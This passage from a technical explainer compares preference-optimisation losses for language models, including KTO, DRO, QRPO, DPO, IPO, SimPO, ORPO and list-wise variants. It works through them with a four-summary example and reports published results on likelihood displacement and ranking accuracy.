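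It also means that a KTO coefficient depends slightly on other examples in the batch. These are responses to other prompts, so KTO doesn't directly compare two answers to the same question. Setting the reference point to 1.5, the average log-ratio of the four summaries, would change none of their coefficients by more than 0.008. The reference point had a larger effect in a full training run, where fixing it at zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

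To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. They fine-tuned Zephyr-β-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO scored 40.0%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6% and DPO 44.1%. DPO did better on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 36.5 to KTO's 31.2.

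Human raters also compared the outputs of two Mistral models, one trained with KTO and one with DPO, with reference answers from the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred KTO's output to the reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

These results are surprising, since splitting a pair discards the record of which two responses people compared. But they come from KTO's inventors. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) left KTO out of its experiments, partly because the paper that introduced SimPO had found KTO weaker than DPO on similar benchmarks.

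The stronger practical argument for KTO is that it can learn from data that doesn't come in pairs. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for a Llama model with seven billion parameters, leaving one good response for every ten bad ones. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set. In another test they kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate against the reference answers was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models more factual, also says KTO is robust to imbalance because it treats good and bad labels separately.

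### Why an absolute target needs a normalising term

KTO reduces a score to a good or bad label, whereas a regression method would use the score itself. Under the ideal policy, the implicit score of a response equals its reward minus β log *Z*(*x*), so a method could train the policy's implicit score to match that target by minimising the squared error. The obstacle is the normalising term *Z*(*x*), the average of exp(*r*/β) over the reference model's responses, which differs from prompt to prompt. It cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but remains when there is only one response.

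Without the normalising term, the targets would be impossible to meet. With β at 0.1 and the labels as rewards, the policy would have to make A about 8,100 times as likely as under the reference model, B about 400 times, C about 150 times and D nearly three times. If every summary has a positive label, every summary would have to become more likely, but the probabilities can't add up to more than one. The normalising term divides all the targets for a prompt by the same factor so that the probabilities add up to one.

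Estimating *Z*(*x*) by sampling rarely works, because a few responses with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns the term instead. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network, *V*, alongside the policy to minimise

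$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The only pair of functions with zero loss is provably the ideal policy and *V*(*x*) = β log *Z*(*x*), if the data can include exactly the responses the reference model might produce. The program can update the two networks separately, without enforcing the connection between them.

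The second network resembles PPO's critic but has a different role. PPO learns from its own responses, so its baseline affects only the noise in its updates. DRO learns from stored responses that some other model or person may have written, so the baseline's contribution does not average out to zero, and a wrong *V* pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When Richemond and colleagues used a single value for all the prompts in a batch, the policy's win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%.

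On UltraFeedback, with PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons using T5 models with 770 million parameters, but in only 57.5% using models with three billion. The strength of KTO's penalty was tuned, so the baseline was set up with some care. But KTO received only a thumbs-up for rewards above the batch average and a thumbs-down for the rest, while DRO used the rewards themselves. Some of DRO's lead may therefore come from better labels.

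Richemond and colleagues also tried to remove the second network. The best *V* for a given policy is the average of the reward minus the implicit score, and substituting it turns the loss into the variance of that difference across responses to the same prompt. Estimating this variance requires at least two responses. With two, the loss compares the difference in rewards with the difference in implicit scores. If a preference label replaces the reward difference, this becomes the loss of IPO, a pair-wise method.

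Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that the normalising term has a known value. Before training, the program samples responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. It then replaces the reward of a training response with its quantile, the share of those reference responses that score no higher. A quantile of 0.9 means that the response did at least as well as 90% of them. For rewards that vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The average of exp(*r*/β) is then the same for every prompt:

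$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

At a β of 0.1, *Z* is about 2,200 and β log *Z* is 0.770, so a response's target probability rises only if the response scores higher than about 77% of the reference model's responses.

The Reddit example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the four labels are quantiles and DRO's second network has learned the best value for the current policy, which is 0.375 if these four summaries are typical. The table omits constant factors, including β in the KTO column.

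| | Rejection sampling, pass mark 0.8 | PPO without penalty, baseline 0.5 | PPO with penalty, or DRO | KTO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.4 | +0.325 | +0.248 | −0.070 |
| B | 0 | +0.1 | −0.275 | +0.235 | −0.670 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.250 | −0.270 |
| D | 0 | −0.4 | −0.175 | −0.249 | −0.570 |

PPO with a penalty and DRO share a column because their gradients agree when the current policy wrote the responses. The DRO and QRPO columns differ by 0.395 in every row because QRPO's normalising term is 0.770 and DRO's learned value is 0.375. The difference between any two summaries is therefore the same in both columns. As the policy improves, DRO's learned value should approach 0.770 and the two columns should converge. QRPO pushes even A down slightly, because the current policy already makes A about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the target is 3.7 times.

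The quantile measures how often a response beats the reference model but not by how much, so a narrow improvement and a huge one can have the same reward. Its accuracy also depends on the number of reference responses, which ranged from one to 20 per prompt in the experiments. With a single reference response, the quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the label is close to a pairwise comparison with the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt for their best results on Magpie-Air, a chat dataset whose responses come from a stronger model than the ones they trained.

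In one comparison, researchers trained 225 models with each of four methods, QRPO, REBEL, DPO and SimPO, and selected the best on separate validation data. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, QRPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 49.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.0% for SimPO and 39.4% for DPO. With a Mistral model on the same data, all three reached 38.8%. Models trained with DPO and SimPO learned to favour longer responses, even though their preference labels came from a reward model designed to resist that bias. Models trained with QRPO and REBEL, which use the reward model's scores directly, showed much less of it. The experiments didn't include PPO, KTO or DRO, so they can't show which point-wise method is best.

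### How much do the bad responses matter?

A common objection to rejection sampling is that a model should also learn from its mistakes. Matrenok and colleagues found some evidence for this on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a solution passed. Their Llama model started with an average pass rate of 20.9%. Fine-tuning it only on correct solutions lowered the rate to 18.8%, while QRPO, which also learns from failed solutions, raised it to 32.7%.

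KTO lost most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained with only desirable examples. Averaged over six benchmarks, it scored 31.1 with a β of 0.1 and 29.6 with a β of 0.01, close to the 29.7 of ordinary fine-tuning.

The case against imitation is weaker when the current policy writes the responses. Pushing correct answers up then gives the same average update as pushing wrong answers down, because subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update. Any difference must come from practical details, such as small samples, several updates per batch, or how the code weights prompts and response lengths.

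In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that RAFT was competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematical reasoning, although it trained only on correct answers. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong.

Whether a model trains on correct or wrong answers can still matter a great deal. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics with only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. Training on correct answers improved accuracy on the first attempt but made the model's solutions less varied, so it solved fewer problems when it had many attempts. Training on wrong answers improved results for any number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Lowering the probability of a wrong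 answer raises the probability of other solutions that were already plausible under the model, whereas repeatedly training on correct answers concentrates probability on the few solutions it has sampled. Both studies used problems whose answers can be checked as right or wrong, unlike a summary with a label of 0.6.

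## What does comparing two responses add?

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the need for the normalising term *Z*(*x*) that DRO and QRPO have to supply. A pair-wise method can also learn directly from people's choices, without a score for either response. However, it controls only the difference between the two responses, so training can widen that difference while making both less likely.

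### From a choice to a probability

Pair-wise methods need a rule that connects choices with scores. Most use the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that one response beats the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

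If the quality labels of the four Reddit summaries serve as rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, judges should choose A over B 57% of the time and A over D 69% of the time. Adding the same number to every reward does not change these percentages. Multiplying every reward by ten raises them to 95% and 99.97%, so the scale of the rewards reflects how consistently judges choose. Real choices do not always fit the model, but it is simple and extends to whole rankings as the Plackett-Luce model.

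In RLHF, developers use this formula to train the reward model. They adjust the model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the policy, so developers don't need to train a reward model first.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective, whose optimal policy π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by *Z*(*x*). Substituting π* into the objective for one prompt shows why no other policy does better:

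$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that vanishes only when π equals π*.

The next step is to solve the formula for π* for the reward. In the difference between the rewards of a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels:

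$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\,\big[\log w(y^+)-\log w(y^-)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference, so the optimal policy determines how often people should choose *y*⁺. The last step puts the policy under training in place of π* and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives a logistic loss:

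$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The *margin* is the difference between the two implicit scores. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model, but no critic, reward model or new samples.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as an implicit score does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and every family of such equivalent rewards contains one that is an implicit score. They assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a network with a limited number of weights cannot do.

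### Which pairs count most

The gradient of the loss shows what one update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight. This weight is β times the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit scores, so a pair affects training more when the policy ranks it wrongly.

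| Pair | Margin | Loss | Coefficient of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair at the start of training | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500β |
| A over D | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426β |
| A over B | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574β |

The partly trained policy already scores A above D, so that pair counts for less than it did at the start, while the pair of A and B counts for more because the policy scores B above A. The difference is modest because the margins are small. At margins of 3 and −3, the coefficients would be 0.047β and 0.953β. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that weighted every pair equally, which could cause the model to degenerate.

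When many judges compare the same two responses, some choose A and others B, so their effects on training partly cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. For A against B, the true chance is 57% if we treat the labels as rewards, and the implied chance is 43%. Training would raise A until the model's margin for A over B reached 0.3, the difference between the rewards, and then stop. With only one recorded choice, training has no stopping point, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. Most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, because they use a single rater or release only the majority's choice.

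DPO did well against PPO in the original experiments. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. When both models summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%. The largest models had six billion parameters.

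### Changing the loss: SLiC and IPO

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which appeared at about the same time as DPO, uses a hinge loss that falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches a fixed target. SLiC therefore stops widening the margin at that target, whereas DPO continues because its loss never reaches zero. Raheja and Pochhi describe SLiC's margin as measured against a reference model, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, say that SLiC compares the policy's own log-probabilities and so does not keep the policy close to the reference model.

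Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to fix a different fault in DPO. If everyone prefers A to D, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward between them. DPO then pushes this difference towards infinity, whatever the value of β, and the policy can end up giving nearly all its probability to one response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that a trained reward model would not have given infinite scores, so removing it also removed a limit on the difference.

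IPO instead maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy, minus the usual divergence penalty. A probability cannot exceed one, so no response can earn an unlimited reward. This leads to a squared loss with a bounded target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

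At a β of 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 between the log-ratios, or a margin of 0.5. If 99% of judges prefer one response to another, the difference that minimizes DPO's loss is 46, which multiplies the reference model's odds by about 10²⁰. For IPO, it is 4.9, which multiplies them by about 134.

The table compares how hard the three losses push the preferred response at different margins, leaving out constant factors. The SLiC row uses a target of 1.

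| Method | Loss at margin *m* | A over D, *m* = 0.3 | A over B, *m* = −0.3 | A well-separated pair, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(*m*) | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.119 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − *m*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO | (*m* − 0.5)² | 0.4 | 1.6 | −3 |

IPO narrows the margin between two responses when it exceeds a target, but that target is the same for every recorded choice, however much the responses differ in quality. A is only slightly better than B and far better than D, yet if each pair has a single recorded choice, both pairs get the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the signal from pairs that are hard to tell apart and weakens the signal from easy ones.

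### Dropping the reference model: SimPO and ORPO

The implicit score measures how much a response's probability has changed, but a program generates text from the probabilities themselves. SimPO's average log-probabilities remove this mismatch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

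Without the averaging, length would distort the comparison. A summary of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total log-probability of −36.1. One of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a total of −24.1, so the total favours the shorter summary even though each of its tokens is less likely. The averages are −1.20 and −1.61, which favour the longer summary. A pair counts for more if the preferred response's lead is smaller than the margin γ.

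Without a reference model, nothing in the loss discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Developers have to limit that movement in other ways, such as using a small learning rate or a short training run.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), by Hong, Lee and Thorne, merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response plus a weighted term that compares the odds of the two responses. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. For the two summaries above, the odds are 0.43 and 0.25. ORPO has no separate SFT model to freeze as a reference. Its fine-tuning term, which DPO lacks, pushes up the probability of the preferred response regardless of the probability of the rejected one.

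### How the preferred response can become less likely

Summary A has a log-ratio of 2 and summary D a log-ratio of −1. Suppose further training lowers them to 0 and −6. The margin doubles to 0.6 and the DPO loss falls from 0.554 to 0.437, but A is now about seven times less likely. The probability taken from A and D has to go to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on which ones.

Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. It seems odd at first, because every DPO update contains a push that raises the preferred response. But the push that lowers the rejected response acts on the same weights. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

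$$\|g^+\|^2-g^+\cdot g^-$$

The first term is the effect of raising the preferred response's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, and it is large when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. If the second term exceeds the first, the preferred response loses probability. The margin still widens, because it changes in proportion to $\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative.

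Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when the model is trained on a single prompt and both responses are one token long. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, at the lowest point of each run. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

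Razin and colleagues explain this displacement using the vector of numbers that a model stores for each token. An update moves the model's internal representation of the prompt toward the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". Both vectors encode refusal, so this shared part largely cancels. The remaining difference can point toward words with a very different meaning, even the opposite one. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, as when it moves from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

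For longer responses, they derived a measure called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It has the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed, but uses the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of the gradients. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the low-scoring subsets they gained probability. Pal and colleagues had suggested edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict the losses.

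Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

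Even with unlimited data, a low DPO loss does not guarantee that a policy will write good responses. In a counterexample from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the starting model writes only two responses, both good, and the dataset contains only those two. A policy can rank them correctly and achieve a lower DPO loss than the starting model, yet usually write a third response that is much worse.

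### Keeping the preferred response likely

One remedy is to add a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, as ORPO does with its own loss. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which instead adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. The penalty grows as the response's probability falls further. In the example above, DPO-Positive would not stop A's log-ratio from falling from 2 to 0, but it would penalize any further fall.

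The team behind Bielik, a Polish language model, tried PPO with its own reward model and found no improvement over DPO. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the team finally chose DPO-Positive, which had outperformed DPO in earlier studies, particularly on pairs with few differences.

Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding a fine-tuning term to the loss prevented the fall in refusal rates, but training with plain DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised the rates more. The scores take little compute because the model reads each pair only once, but discarding 95% of a dataset makes sense only if the remaining pairs cover the task. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also recommends focusing on the data and finds that the quality of the preferred responses affects the results much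 more than that of the rejected ones.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the divergence penalty. The penalty on each response depends on *t*, the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. For the usual divergence, the penalty is *t* log *t*, which is lowest when *t* is about 0.37. This does no harm if the penalty covers every possible response, because the probabilities have to add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. An optimal policy under that weaker penalty gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

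SquaredPO instead uses the penalty (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. The resulting loss resembles DPO with a separate β for each response. If a response's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference model.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with both methods and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries:

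| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse that DPO suffered, but at 51% it barely improved on the starting model. The settings were standard for DPO, so tuning might help SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

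Other recent methods treat the two responses unequally. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that the preferred response's implicit score rose early in DPO training and fell after about 1,000 steps. With ACPO's asymmetric constraints, training acted mainly on the rejected response, and the preferred one's score stayed steady. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimisation inside another for the same purpose. The problem remains open, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) starts from it. It counts a small change to the weights as favourable if the change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, whereas the DPO loss requires only that the margin between them grow.

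### Do the trained models rank responses correctly?

Chen and colleagues tested how well models rank preference pairs after pair-wise training. Their measure, *ranking accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They used the model's probabilities rather than its implicit scores because text is sampled from the probabilities. A model can therefore fail on a pair that its implicit scores rank correctly.

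Chen and colleagues tested publicly available models trained with DPO or RLHF, and most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where a coin toss would score 50%. For four models, they also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve on the AlpacaFarm dataset. The perfect policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where α is the share of raters who preferred the winning response. This accuracy depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

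| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with perfect training | Accuracy per token | The same with perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first column is below chance partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities. The per-token figures correct for length, but they do not describe how the model generates text. The figures for perfect training are probably too high, because the formula treats a preference as almost certain if all the raters agreed on it, although a larger group might have been divided.

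Chen and colleagues followed three models through DPO training on a dialogue dataset to find out what goes wrong. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they sampled 1,000 training pairs and checked how many times the model's ranking of the two responses changed. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

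They attribute this to the reference model. If it assigns the rejected response a log-probability *c* higher than the chosen one's, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss for that pair falls below −log σ(β*c*). Summary D is about half as long as A, so the reference model might well assign it a log-probability 20 higher. With a β of 0.1, the loss for A over D would then have to fall from 0.554 to below 0.127 for A to become more likely than D. Training usually stops long before most pairs reach such a low loss, because the model starts to overfit.

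However, training can succeed and still leave responses in the wrong order. If the labels are the true rewards, the optimal policy would raise the log-odds of A against D by only 8, too little to overcome a deficit of 20. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

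These figures come from models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models would score. The underlying difficulty remains, however. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists it among DPO's known limitations, alongside falling likelihood, and later theory suggests that longer training would not always fix it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited, error-free data if the policy cannot represent every distribution.

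Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the best response a probability proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, the middle one $e^{\theta}$ and the worst one 1, so it can make the middle response more likely only by making the best less likely. At the start, θ is zero and all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, DPO raises θ to fit them. With a β of 2, θ ends up near 0.5, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses become 19%, 51% and 31%. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would move θ in the opposite direction, because it maximises the average reward instead of fitting the most frequent comparisons.

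Chen and colleagues' figures for perfect training assume a policy with no limits on what it can represent, so part of the gap they measured may be impossible for any real model trained with the DPO loss to close. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to make up for what the policy cannot represent. They report that it matches held-out human preferences better than DPO.

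## How can a loss use a whole ranked list?

A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a pair-wise loss can train on a list by using its pairs. Other losses treat the ranking as a whole, and some also use the numerical quality labels behind it. In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the implicit score of response *i* and $\psi_i$ is its quality label. The four Reddit summaries have labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which give the order A, B, C, D. Their implicit scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0 and −0.1, so the policy ranks B above A.

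### Every pair in the list

The simplest list loss adds up the DPO loss over all pairs with different labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

For a list of two, this is ordinary DPO. In a longer list, each response's coefficient is the sum of the contributions from every pair it belongs to. At the start of training, all implicit scores are zero and these contributions are equal in size, so the coefficient depends only on how many responses rank below and above it. For four responses, the coefficients from best to worst are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, in units of β.

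With the partly trained policy, they are +1.450 for A, +0.157 for B, −0.353 for C and −1.255 for D. Training therefore still pushes B up slightly, although B's probability has already grown too much. The pair with A pushes B down by 0.574, but the pairs with C and D push it up by 0.378 and 0.354.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, also treat all pairs alike, but use a different score and a different penalty. They score a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model:

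$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\sum_{\psi_i<\psi_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)\;-\;\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best},t}\mid x,y_{\text{best},<t})$$

The first part penalizes wrongly ordered pairs, and the second fine-tunes the model on the best response in the list. The responses can come from any source. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues combined four samples from the starting model with the two responses already in the dataset, and ranked all six with a reward model.

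A pair adds nothing to the loss once it is in the right order, however narrow the gap between the two scores. An earlier method for summarisation required a gap that grew with the difference in rank. Yuan and colleagues dropped this requirement because their method worked well without it and tuning the size of the gap took time.

In Yuan and colleagues' loss, fine-tuning gives every token of the best response a coefficient of 1, while each wrongly ordered pair adds 1 divided by the length of the response, or 0.05 per token for a 20-token summary. Multiplying the ranking part by 10 or 100 gave worse results in preliminary tests. Much of the method's effect therefore seems to come from imitating the best response. This fits Yuan and colleagues' observation that the trained models' rewards come close to the highest reward among the sampled responses.

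### The likelihood of a full ranking

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a judge picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until none are left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

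$$p(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For the four summaries, the judge has to make three picks, since the last one is forced:

| Correct pick | Summaries still available | Chance under the policy's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 25.6% |
| B | B, C, D | 46.4% |
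| C | C, D | 52.5% |

Multiplying the three chances gives a probability of 0.0623 for the order A, B, C, D. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, 2.776. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a random guess would have a loss of log 24, or 3.178. The partly trained policy does better than guessing, but it assigns a higher probability, 0.0708, to the order B, A, C, D.

List-wise DPO puts implicit scores into this formula for the same reason DPO puts them into the Bradley-Terry model. The normalising term *Z*(*x*) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator at each pick, so it cancels. Liu and colleagues point out that the original DPO paper included this version but did not test it.

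Each pick contributes separately to the gradient. The response that the judge should pick gets a coefficient of 1 minus its current chance of being picked, and every other available response gets minus its own chance. B, for example, gets −0.345 at the first pick, where A should win, and +0.536 at the second, where B should win. In units of β, the total coefficients are +0.744 for A, +0.191 for B, −0.016 for C and −0.919 for D.

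D has the largest coefficient because it is among the losers at every pick. This imbalance exists from the start of training, when the coefficients for four responses are +0.750, +0.417, −0.083 and −1.083, and it is larger for longer lists. With eight responses, the best one starts at +0.875 and the worst at −1.718. In contrast, the all-pairs loss initially pushes the best response up as hard as it pushes the worst one down.

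A ranking's probability also depends on the direction of the picks, which the finished ranking does not show. If a judge instead removed the worst summary first and worked upwards, with chances proportional to $e^{-s}$, the same scores would give the order A, B, C, D a probability of 0.0549.

Nagpal (2025) found, in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, that Plackett-Luce has the same form as the Cox model, a standard tool for analysing survival times in medicine. For each death, the Cox model gives the probability that this patient, out of all those still alive, would be the next to die. Plackett-Luce uses the same formula for the probability that a response is picked next from those not yet ranked. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. The corresponding assumption for responses fails when some readers love one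 response and others hate it, while nearly everyone finds another acceptable. Nagpal therefore expects Plackett-Luce to misjudge preferences on polarising topics, but the paper includes no experiment measuring the size of the error.

### PRO adds reward gaps

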